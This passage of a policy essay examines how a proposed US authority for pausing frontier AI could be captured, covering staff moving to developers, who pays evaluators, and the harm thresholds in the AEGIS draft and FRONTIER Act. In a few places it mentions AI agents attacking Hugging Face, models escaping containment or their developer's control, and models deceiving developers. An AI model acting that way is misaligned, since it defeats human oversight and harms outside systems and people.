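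Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings during her time at the Fed. She later sued, alleging that the New York Fed had fired her for following Beim's recommendations. The New York Fed denied her claims, and a federal court dismissed the suit. In 2014, ProPublica and NPR reported on the recordings, and Senator Joe Manchin said at a hearing that they showed supervisors wanted her to soften her findings (transcript in the Senate Banking Committee's *Regulatory Capture*, 2015). One examiner's recordings cannot show how the whole institution behaved, but these date from 2012, well after Dudley had received Beim's report.

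At the same hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Sherrod Brown, quoted a Fed supervisor as saying that a bank earning four to five billion dollars a quarter was "very hard to challenge". This is close to Kwak's account of status, since large profits do not show that a bank is safe. Brown also raised a case reported the previous day, in which an examiner left the New York Fed for Goldman Sachs and then received confidential information from a former colleague.

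Dudley had spent 21 years at Goldman Sachs. He told the senators that the New York Fed had put more senior people on the front line, required examiners to move to another institution after three to five years, and made speaking up a factor in their annual reviews. Important decisions now went to a committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve, where New York had only three of the 16 members. Examiners also did more reviews comparing several banks at once, which may help an examiner who has grown used to one bank's practices see them differently.

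The New York Fed's failures do not show that resident examination generally leads to capture. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier research on bank examiners tended not to find it. METR's team can also publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, a protection Segarra lacked. If its reports became milder over time, outsiders could at least notice and ask why.

### Moves between developers and evaluators

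People already move in both directions between AI developers and the bodies that test their models. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Paul Christiano ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, founded the research centre where METR began, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Britain's AI Security Institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, to senior posts.

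Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. The institute had tested one of Anthropic's models the previous autumn. There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job influenced the tests. Conrad Stosz, another former head, joined Transluce, an evaluator rather than a developer.

These prominent individuals are not a representative sample, so their careers show that the routes exist but not how many people take them. They also show why a pause authority could hardly refuse to hire from developers. Few people know how to train or test a frontier model, and most of them learned at a handful of companies. An authority that excluded them would instead depend more on the developers' explanations.

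A new pause authority would have to recruit most of its staff at once, and none of them would have done the job before. The New York Fed faced a milder version of this problem after the financial crisis, when it was expanding its supervision group by about 18%. The *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) warned that recruits with valuable industry experience could take time to develop a supervisory perspective. Several of the group's key officers and managers also had no supervisory background, which made the problem worse.

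Pay makes it hard to keep such people. The Patent Office pays examiners with about two years' experience roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while those with a law degree can start at up to $160,000 if they leave. The gap is much wider in AI. The US government's ordinary pay scale stops at about $200,000, whereas developers can offer senior researchers several times as much, partly in shares. Suppose an official earning $200,000 a year could earn $1 million a year at a developer for five years. The move would be worth an extra $4 million before tax. If leniency raised the official's chance of getting the job by ten percentage points, its expected value to the official would be $400,000, or two years' salary.

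### Cooling-off periods, rotation and pay

Federal ethics law bars executive-branch officials from working on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating for a job. It does not stop an official from being lenient in the hope of a later offer. It also does not cover employees of METR or a private verifier, so Congress or their contracts would have to impose similar rules on them.

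A cooling-off period makes officials wait before they can work for, or represent, the companies they regulated. The SEC's version is narrow. POGO points out that Robert Khuzami, the agency's former head of enforcement, could not appear before it on behalf of his new law firm's clients for a year, but could still advise the firm behind the scenes. A stricter rule would bar officials from taking such jobs altogether. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that such limits can deter talented people from joining an agency, and that the revolving door may lead officials to work harder even if it biases their decisions.

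The deterrent could be especially strong in AI, where a researcher who spends a year away from frontier models may fall badly behind. The authority could partly compensate former staff by paying them during the wait. If it had 200 technical staff, a fifth left each year and each received $500,000, this would cost $20 million a year. That is a lot for a small agency, but little compared with the billions a mistaken decision could cost. Congress could also limit the ban to companies whose models the official had recently judged. This would work for an evaluator assigned to one developer, but not for the head of the authority, who would judge every developer's models.

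Reforms of Wall Street research offer some evidence that restrictions drive people away. After regulators tried to separate stock analysts from investment banking, 31.1% of the star analysts who left investment banks went to hedge funds and similar investors, up from 24.1%, according to the Cato Institute. These figures cover only analysts who left, so they do not show how much talent the banks lost overall.

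Rotation is meant to prevent cultural capture. The New York Fed's limit of three to five years looks too long for AI, since a developer may release several generations of models in that time. It would also do little about an examiner who adopts the bank's outlook within three weeks. But an evaluator who changes companies every few months never learns where to look. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI and Transluce's six weeks leave little time to become too friendly, but also little time to understand a complicated organisation. An authority could instead stagger the moves so that each team always has both newcomers and people who know the company well.

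Higher pay directly reduces the career incentive and makes recruitment easier, but the authority would struggle to match the developers' offers. Even equal pay would not change the outlook of an official who admired the company. Leaver's results suggest that long, secure appointments might do more to make officials willing to offend a developer. She also recommended appointing fewer mid-career professionals who care strongly about their peers' opinion and their next job, but this would be difficult because those are the people who understand frontier models. The authority could combine long appointments with shorter postings at each developer, so that officials could build a career without needing a job from a company they had judged or spending years in its offices.

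## Who pays the authority and its evaluators

Long appointments, paid waiting periods and competitive salaries all cost money, and whoever supplies it may gain influence over the authority. The extent of that influence depends on whether the funder can set the amount, choose the evaluator and stop the payments. A developer that can do all three can reward a lenient evaluator and drop a strict one. A developer that only pays a fee fixed by law has very little influence over its regulator.

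### Four ways to pay

Under general taxation, the legislature votes the regulator a budget, usually every year. User fees are charges, set by law, that regulated companies pay to fund their regulator. Member dues fund a body through which an industry regulates itself. Under issuer-pays, the party being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator. The term comes from credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond pays an agency to rate it.

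| Arrangement | Who sets the amount | Who chooses the judge | Who can stop paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | The legislature | The government | The legislature |
| User fee | The legislature, or the regulator under rules in the law | The government | The legislature; a company only by leaving the regulated business |
| Member dues | The body's board | The body's board | Any member, unless the law makes membership compulsory |
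| Issuer-pays | The company and its judge, by negotiation | The company | The company |

Taxes could fund a pause authority while developers pay the private evaluators who supply its evidence. Both the FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS draft allow this. The evaluators would then have a financial reason to favour a developer, even though the officials who rely on them would not.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

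Investors used to pay for bond ratings. Moody's began charging issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds, before and after S&P's switch. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

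S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had a greater conflict of interest, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. If S&P had simply become more optimistic, it should have raised its ratings of other bonds too. An AI evaluator with the same bias would be reliable in routine cases but least reliable when assessing its largest customers and the most dangerous models.

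But a higher rating is not necessarily a worse one. The benchmark was another agency's opinion, so it cannot show which agency was more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) used actual defaults and found that after agencies adopted issuer-pays, they became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that investors paid. S&P's earlier ratings may therefore have been too harsh.

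One possible reason is that a company shares more information with an agency it pays. The extra information would help most with weak bonds, whose prospects are hard to judge, so it could explain some of the pattern Jiang and colleagues found, though it less easily explains the link with higher fees. The two studies leave open whether having issuers pay made ratings worse overall, but they give good reason to expect bias where the evaluator has most to gain.

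Changing who pays does not necessarily remove the bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises research in which participants who rated companies for investors tended to give ratings that suited their clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that expert readers are a useful check whoever pays.

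*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, argues that regulators probably distorted ratings more by relying on them, for instance in deciding how much capital a bank must hold, than issuers did by paying for them. In its model, issuer-pays is efficient if it can force disclosure, and concern for reputation keeps ratings reasonably sound. When regulators rely on a rating, a favourable one is worth money even if no investor believes it. An evaluator's report would have the same kind of value for a developer if it determined whether the Commerce Department could seek a halt.

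### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that the method of payment causes false reports comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required highly polluting plants to have regular environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who reported its emissions to the state regulator. For two years, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system on about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, while the others continued to hire their own auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

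The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could not look for a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so they did not depend on the plant for their money.
3. Independent technicians returned to some plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

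Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. For particulate matter, they reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were also more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters.

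The plants with the new audits also reduced their pollution, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. This reduction was modest, but it came without any change to the pollution limits or penalties. The regulator had better information, and plants that could no longer hide a violation had more reason to stop it. Similarly, a pause authority's existing legal powers could have more effect if its evaluators had less reason to please developers.

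The experiment changed several things at once, so its main comparison cannot show how much each contributed. A law that copied only the random assignment might achieve much less. The re-checks would also be harder to copy in AI, because while a technician can put a second probe in the same chimney, two competent evaluators can examine the same model and honestly disagree about whether it would deceive its developer.

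An authority could still re-check the parts of an evaluation that have a definite answer, such as whether a model completed a particular cyberattack in a test environment. It could pay evaluators for accuracy on those parts and a flat fee for the rest. Paying a bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator on matters of judgement would be a mistake, because both evaluators would try to guess the conventional answer.

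### What drug companies' fees buy

Under a user fee system, a company can't choose who evaluates it, but legislators may attach conditions to the fee that help the company in other ways. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 required drug companies to help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. In return, the FDA had to act on 90% of applications by a deadline. Congress shortened the target for standard drugs to ten months in 1997 and kept a six-month target for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

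The FDA's average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Critics of the law said it made the FDA too dependent on drug companies for funds. The FDA keeps a company's fee even if it rejects the drug, so the companies do not buy approvals. However, Congress has to renew the programme every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance targets with the industry beforehand. The companies therefore have some say over the terms of the funding, though not over each decision.

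Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, studied the deadlines with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in 2008. They used the approval times of all drugs with a new active ingredient that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. The FDA approved many drugs just before the deadline, and these were more likely to develop safety problems than drugs that received more time. One of the drugs approved just before the deadline was the painkiller Vioxx, whose maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

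The FDA disputed the findings. According to CTV News, the agency's own figures also showed higher withdrawals for drugs approved close to the deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because withdrawals are rare, a few drugs can decide whether a difference is significant. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse. Carpenter and his colleagues rechecked their statistics and stood by them.

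Difficult drugs might both take longer to review and cause more trouble afterwards, but this alone would not explain why drugs approved just before the deadline had more problems than those approved after it, whose reviews took longer still. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that these approvals had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. This makes a chance result less likely, although both studies had the same lead researcher and used data from the same agency.

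The studies provide more evidence about deadlines than about fees. Congress could have imposed the same deadlines on a tax-funded FDA, or charged the fees without them. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that safety might improve if approvals depended less on deadline pressure and more on stable growth in the agency's resources. Psychiatric Times quotes his team's view that extra staff could make reviews just as efficient without the added risk. The fees clearly made reviews faster and probably increased the agency's capacity, but there is little evidence here that the fees themselves made it more lenient.

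Deadlines could do more harm at a pause authority than at the FDA. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. Under many designs for AI regulation, the developer may go ahead unless an official stops it. A developer would then benefit from answering questions slowly, because an unfinished review would have the same result as a favourable one. The authority could avoid this by suspending the deadline while it waits for the developer.

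### Hourly fees for nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, depends even more heavily on fees. Apart from some excluded activities, Congress requires it to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It bills them by the hour for reviews and inspections and collects most of the rest through annual charges. A reactor operator cannot choose a different regulator, and it cannot keep its licence if it stops paying.

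Hourly billing gives a regulator no reason to approve anything quickly. Any bias it creates should be towards longer reviews, although Congress limits this at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by setting the agency's total budget. Companies have a legitimate complaint if they pay for unnecessary work, and small companies feel the cost most. A pause authority that billed developers by the hour would need someone outside it to check the bills.

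Politicians can also use fees to hurry a regulator. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set deadlines of no more than 18 months for decisions on new reactors, and to enforce them by capping the hourly fees it could recover. Once a review reaches the cap, the regulator has to find other money or end the review. An AI authority with capped fees would face this choice most often with the newest and most complicated models, which take longest to understand.

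### Pay that does not depend on the result

There is not yet a settled way to pay evaluators of frontier AI. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Anthropic's AEGIS draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

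That clause forbids the crudest bargain, a bonus for a favourable report. But by itself it does not stop a developer from hiring somebody else the following year. Suppose an evaluator earns a profit of $5 million a year from a developer, which renews the contract with 90% probability after a mild report. An evaluator that wins the next renewal and keeps writing mild reports can expect about ten more years of work, worth $50 million. If a severe report lowers the chance of that renewal to 50%, its expected cost to the evaluator is

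(0.9 − 0.5) × $50 million = $20 million

The evaluator's expected loss is four years' profit, even though its fee for each report is fixed. The prospect of losing that profit creates the same incentive as the fear of losing access to models.

Congress could weaken the incentive by giving each evaluator a single term of, say, three years with a developer, with no early dismissal or renewal. The evaluator would then have no future contract with that developer to protect, although it might still want a reputation for leniency among other developers. The drawback is that an evaluator would have to leave just as it had come to understand the company.

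### Accenture at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, so some of Anthropic's investment will presumably go to Accenture, but the announcement does not state a fee. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* describes the deal as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, which the announcement does not say.

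Even a fee of $200 million a year would matter little to Accenture as a whole. ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) reports revenue of $18.72 billion for the quarter that ended in May, and at that rate the fee would be less than 0.3% of annual revenue. The managers of Faculty, the specialist AI unit that leads the evaluation, may care much more about the contract because their own results could depend on it.

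Accenture's other business with Anthropic creates a more serious conflict of interest. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff and joint products for corporate customers (Accenture, 2025). They also agreed to invest together in a centre for designing products based on Claude. A severe report about Claude could therefore hurt products that Accenture sells to its clients, even if Anthropic never complained.

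The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes a letter about embedded evaluators that more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published on the day of the announcement. The signatories accept that evaluators may be paid, but not contingent on their findings, and say that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, whatever the payment terms of its evaluation contract.

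The arrangement has some advantages. It is not exclusive, and Accenture may offer the same service to other developers, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic. Accenture also knows how large organisations use AI, which a small research nonprofit may not. Anthropic says it is paying directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. METR's placement also gives outsiders a second opinion to compare with Accenture's. METR is funded by philanthropic donors and takes no money from AI companies.

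METR (2026) reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, roughly a third of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in embedded evaluation in an average year. If pooled funding does not arrive, evaluators paid by developers could soon do most of the evaluation.

### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

Anthropic acknowledges the danger in its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, which uses the term "evaluator shopping" for companies seeking out the evaluators who will ask least of them and be most generous. Shopping can work even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that five evaluators form independent opinions about a model, and each has a 60% chance of concluding that it is too dangerous to release. An evaluator picked at random has a 40% chance of clearing it. The chance that at least one of the five would clear it is

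1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

A developer that could identify that evaluator in advance would get its clearance in 92% of such cases. In practice, the figure would be lower because the evaluators would see much of the same evidence, so their opinions would not be independent. The developer would also be partly guessing, although past reports and preliminary conversations would show much about each evaluator's views.

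Anthropic's framework suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning. The agencies could then randomly assign highly rated evaluators to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. The framework also mentions a common industry fund. Together, these measures would come close to the Gujarat system and do far more than a rule about the form of payment.

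One enforcement option in the framework would let an agency reject an evaluation if the evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or lacked enough time or access. The agency could then prohibit the developer from deploying further covered models until it fixed the problem. Developers would have less reason to shop for a lenient evaluator if a rejected report could delay their next release.

Anthropic told Reuters that the AEGIS draft represents the framework's proposals, but press accounts of the draft mention only the registry and the rule on pay, not ratings or random assignment. If the draft omits both, it lets developers pay evaluators without random assignment, the best protection against the consequences. Congress could add random assignment in a sentence or two, and it would be awkward for Anthropic to object because it suggested the measure itself.

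Random assignment would be harder to run than to legislate, because only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model well and some would have to decline assignments for conflicts of interest or lack of staff. If only two were available, a developer could prepare for both. The agency that rated the evaluators would also become a target for capture, since a developer might find it easier to get a strict evaluator's rating lowered than to influence the evaluator's report.

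The ratings could be misleading as long as developers decide how much each evaluator sees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for giving its four assessors very different amounts of time and access. A thin report might come from a careless evaluator or from a careful one that saw very little, and the agency could easily confuse the two if it based its ratings on published reasoning. It would need to standardise access before it could compare the evaluators fairly.

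### A standards body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deployment in the United States.

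The White House was reviewing a similar proposal within days, according to a Bloomberg report they cite. As described, the body would examine models only before release, so it would not cover training or internal use. The 30-day window also raises the problem of deadlines, unless a model has to wait until the tests are finished.

Member dues are safer than issuer-pays in that no single developer can replace an examiner it dislikes. But developers share an interest in modest standards, so they could influence the body together. FINRA guards against this with a board on which public governors outnumber industry representatives. Counting seats would not reveal the "composition drift" that Nguyen and colleagues warn of, in which the public members' conflicts of interest change over time and move the board away from public priorities.

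One proposal would divide the work by who pays for it. Only money from outside the industry would fund the specifications of what counts as safe. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research organisation RAND, would carry out the evaluations. This would keep companies' money away from the decision about what is safe, where a small influence could affect every model. But the testing tools can also skew the results. If they tested hacking thoroughly and deception poorly, evaluators would tend to find more hacking than deception.

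Nguyen and colleagues would also tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including access to models that a developer uses only internally, so that the developer could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access. This protection is useful while participation is voluntary, but a developer could break such a contract more easily than a statute.

### Companies that leave and legislators who cut

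FINRA has thousands of member firms, and it can anger almost any of them without endangering its budget. A body for frontier AI would have only a handful of large payers. If five developers split a $500 million budget equally and one left, the body would lose $100 million. It would have to cut its work by a fifth or raise each remaining developer's dues to $125 million, which might persuade another to leave. Officials considering a halt would know about this risk to their budget.

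Compulsory payment would remove the threat of developers leaving, but a badly designed charge could still reduce the authority's income whenever it ordered a halt. If each developer paid 0.2% of its revenue, and a halt cut one company's revenue from $50 billion to $40 billion, the authority would lose $20 million. A charge for each release would have a similar effect, since the authority would lose a fee for every model it stopped. Congress could avoid both problems by fixing each developer's payment several years ahead and letting the authority keep a reserve.

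Funding the authority through general taxation avoids dependence on any developer, but developers can still lobby legislators to cut its budget, which attracts less attention than lobbying against a particular halt. After such a cut, the authority would keep its legal powers but lose the engineers it needed to use them. It might then delegate more of its work to the companies it regulated, as the FAA has.

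Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from annual budget fights by letting it draw money from the Federal Reserve, up to a limit. In July 2025 a new Congress lowered that limit from 12% of a measure of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5%. Many of the legislators had opposed the bureau for years on principle, so this was not necessarily capture, but it shows that protected funding lasts only as long as enough legislators want it. If a pause authority were funded by a charge fixed by statute, opponents would at least have to pass a law in public to cut its funding, whereas an annual budget can shrink without anyone having to defend the cut.

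## Who writes the definition of danger

A pause authority with secure funding and honest officials could still fail to stop a dangerous model, because it can act only when a model meets the trigger threshold in its statute. A developer that has shaped the wording of that threshold has little need to influence the officials who apply it. The wording applies to every case until Congress amends the law, whereas a company that lobbies officials has to do so again for each halt.

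### Six choices in a trigger threshold

Whoever drafts a trigger threshold makes at least six choices, any one of which can make a halt almost impossible or almost automatic.

| Choice | A halt almost never follows | A halt almost always follows |
|---|---|---|
| Which models count | Only models above a very high line for training compute | Every general-purpose model |
| Which test | One that the developer designs | Any test by anybody |
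| How much elicitation | One attempt, no tools, safeguards on | Thousands of attempts, expert help, safeguards off |
| What score | The model reliably completes a whole attack | The model once completes any step of an attack |
| What harm | Mass deaths within days, from a short list of causes | Any harm, at any time, from any cause |
| What proof | The government proves that nothing short of a halt would work | The developer proves that the model is safe |

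Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance, and it can determine the score. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a cyberattack on each independent attempt. If testers allow one attempt, the model scores 5%. If they allow 50 and count any success, it scores 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A threshold of 50% would clear the model with one attempt but flag it with 50. Testers could honestly choose either rule, since allowing 50 attempts better represents an attacker who can retry easily, and allowing one better represents an attacker whose first failure would raise the alarm.

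The treatment of safeguards matters just as much. One ground for action in Anthropic's June framework is an assessment that models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with active safeguards. This test is sensible for a release but poorly suited to training or internal use, because the developer's staff may work without the safeguards that customers face, and a thief who copied the weights could try to remove them.

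A drafter can also make halts rare without setting any one condition unreasonably high, by requiring a model to meet several conditions at once. If a dangerous model has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of six conditions, it meets all six only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Halts become more common if any one condition is enough. Six independent triggers that each catch a harmless model 10% of the time would together catch it 47% of the time.

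Some current demands are near the automatic end. Zvi Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that eight states suing OpenAI want a court to forbid the creation of models capable of recursive self-improvement until the company can ensure they will be aligned with human values. Nobody yet knows how to ensure this, so an order worded that way would amount to an indefinite ban.

### The harm threshold in the AEGIS draft

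Anthropic's AEGIS draft lies near the other end. According to CNA, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's evasion of its developer's control.

The AEGIS draft's list of causes omits AI-powered fraud, as Mother Jones points out. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures for deaths and damage, but its list also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as extortion and theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A billion-dollar fraud run by an AI system could therefore count under the FRONTIER Act, but under the AEGIS draft only if it involved a cyberattack or an escape.

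Automated research, the fourth danger in Anthropic's June framework, does not appear in press accounts of the draft's list either. A developer that is automating its own research has an obvious interest in this omission. Automated research might still lead to a halt through one of the other causes, but only once somebody could show that an attack or an escape was imminent, when the research that made it possible would already have been done.

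In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the harm must arise from a single incident, so twenty incidents that each killed 40 people would not reach the threshold, although 800 people would die. The definition of property excludes a loss in the value of shares, so investors' losses in a stock market crash caused by a model would not count toward the threshold. The text also requires a "foreseeable and material risk" without setting a minimum probability. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether a 0.5% chance of 100,000 deaths is material, although the expected toll is 500.

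Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects most strongly to the standard of proof. In comments collected in Mowshowitz's thezvi post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he says the head of the agency would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The court would not defer to this judgement. The draft also tells the court to consider the harm that a halt would do to the developer and others, but does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Calvin concludes that a court would probably find it harder to restrict a frontier model under the draft than under existing law, particularly because state courts would lose powers they now have.

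His complaint about the one-sided instruction is a little too strong. The court would reach that instruction only after the government had shown that a catastrophe was imminent, and any sensible judge would weigh that heavily. But the judge would already have heard why no milder measure would work, so an explicit instruction to consider the developer's losses as well would encourage the judge to give them extra weight, as the biased body in the earlier example did when it counted a developer's costs three times.

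There is a respectable reason to require a high standard of proof for a shutdown. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who calls the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act in key ways, says that someone who took safety seriously might still limit the shutdown power if they did not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. Anthropic has some grounds for distrust, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June. A high standard of proof makes a pretextual halt harder to obtain, but it also makes a justified one harder. A ban on political motives or a fast appeal would target the abuse more directly.

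### What "imminent" requires

The most consequential word in both texts is probably "imminent". The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the harm. Read literally, the definition requires only that the risk exist today, even if the deaths would come next year. Under the ordinary meaning of "imminent", the deaths themselves would have to be close. A Secretary who wanted to avoid a halt could adopt the ordinary meaning and reject nearly every referral without misstating any evidence.

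This reading would exclude dangers as serious as the 737 MAX's. After the first crash, the FAA's own assumptions implied only about a 3% chance of another before the software fix was ready. Few lawyers would call that imminent, yet the second crash came three months after the FAA made its estimate. A halt to training would be even harder to justify, because an unfinished model usually poses no danger until months later.

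The FRONTIER Act applies a different standard to private verifiers' routine assessments. Verifiers judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, taking account of both probability and size. This is close to the comparison a neutral authority would make. But even if a verifier concluded that a model failed this standard, the Secretary would have no ground for an emergency order unless the risk was also imminent.

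In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposes dropping the requirement. According to Hot Air, a conservative site that is scathing about his motives, he would also let an agency set the capability thresholds, and he names CAISI. These changes would make halts much easier to order, but an agency would write the definition instead of Congress, and fewer people would be watching.

### Anthropic's reply that the figures are Californian

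Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in October by saying that the company had "pulled directly" from existing standards in California law when it set the risk threshold. He is right about the figures. The California statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

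But the figures serve a different purpose in California. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, is mainly about transparency. Its definition determines which risks developers must address in their published safety plans, and the law gives no official the power to halt a model. A high threshold in such a law leaves some risks undisclosed, but in a law on halts it means that the government must let any model below the threshold run. The draft adds a requirement that the risk be imminent, which Cimino's answer about California does not explain.

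California is also not an entirely independent authority for Anthropic to cite. The company backed SB 53 and similar bills in New York and Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. This does not show that Anthropic chose the figures. Mowshowitz describes them as a compromise between people who wanted lower thresholds and an industry that wanted higher ones.

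Once a compromise of this kind becomes law, other drafters copy it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that another federal proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act, largely follows the state laws' definitions of catastrophic risk and of a frontier model. Copying avoids some argument and spares companies from following several definitions. But a company that influences the first law may also influence later ones without further effort. Drafters can still choose different figures. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill, defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

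Mowshowitz tests the threshold against the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He argues that the attack would not trigger anything, because it caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage, though any reasonable person would want it reported. He appears to be wrong about reporting, since Cimino says the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. A halt is also possible in principle, because the threshold concerns the risk of harm rather than harm already done. The Commerce Department could argue that agents able to break into Hugging Face might soon do something far worse.

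Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The department would find it hard to persuade a judge that the first such incident was imminent on the evidence of much smaller ones. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the FRONTIER Act, finds a similar gap in that bill. Three of the four kinds of incident in the bill's definition involve no harm, so officials would learn about many small events but could act only on large ones.

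Cimino concedes that the bar cannot be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and that it is "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". He also says the draft does not replace national security authorities or export controls, which is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on any other agency suspending a model. If he is right, the ban is narrower than press accounts suggest, and the government could still use those cruder powers to stop a model that fell below the threshold.

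Congress has not enacted the draft, so no policy has shifted and the draft is not an example of regulatory capture. But it is unusually good evidence of what a developer wants, because the June framework gives a baseline in the company's own words. Between June and October, "significant risk" became "imminent" risk, and one of the four listed dangers apparently disappeared. Cimino says the draft reflects the concerns of legislators who are reluctant to pass any law unless it constrains regulation. That is plausible, but it explains the limits on state law better than the stricter test for halts.

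### Counting computing power

The harm threshold matters only for models that the law covers, and both proposals begin with the amount of computation used in training. Legislators like this measure because a developer knows it before training ends and can calculate it from a few facts. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁵ operations. One with 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶.

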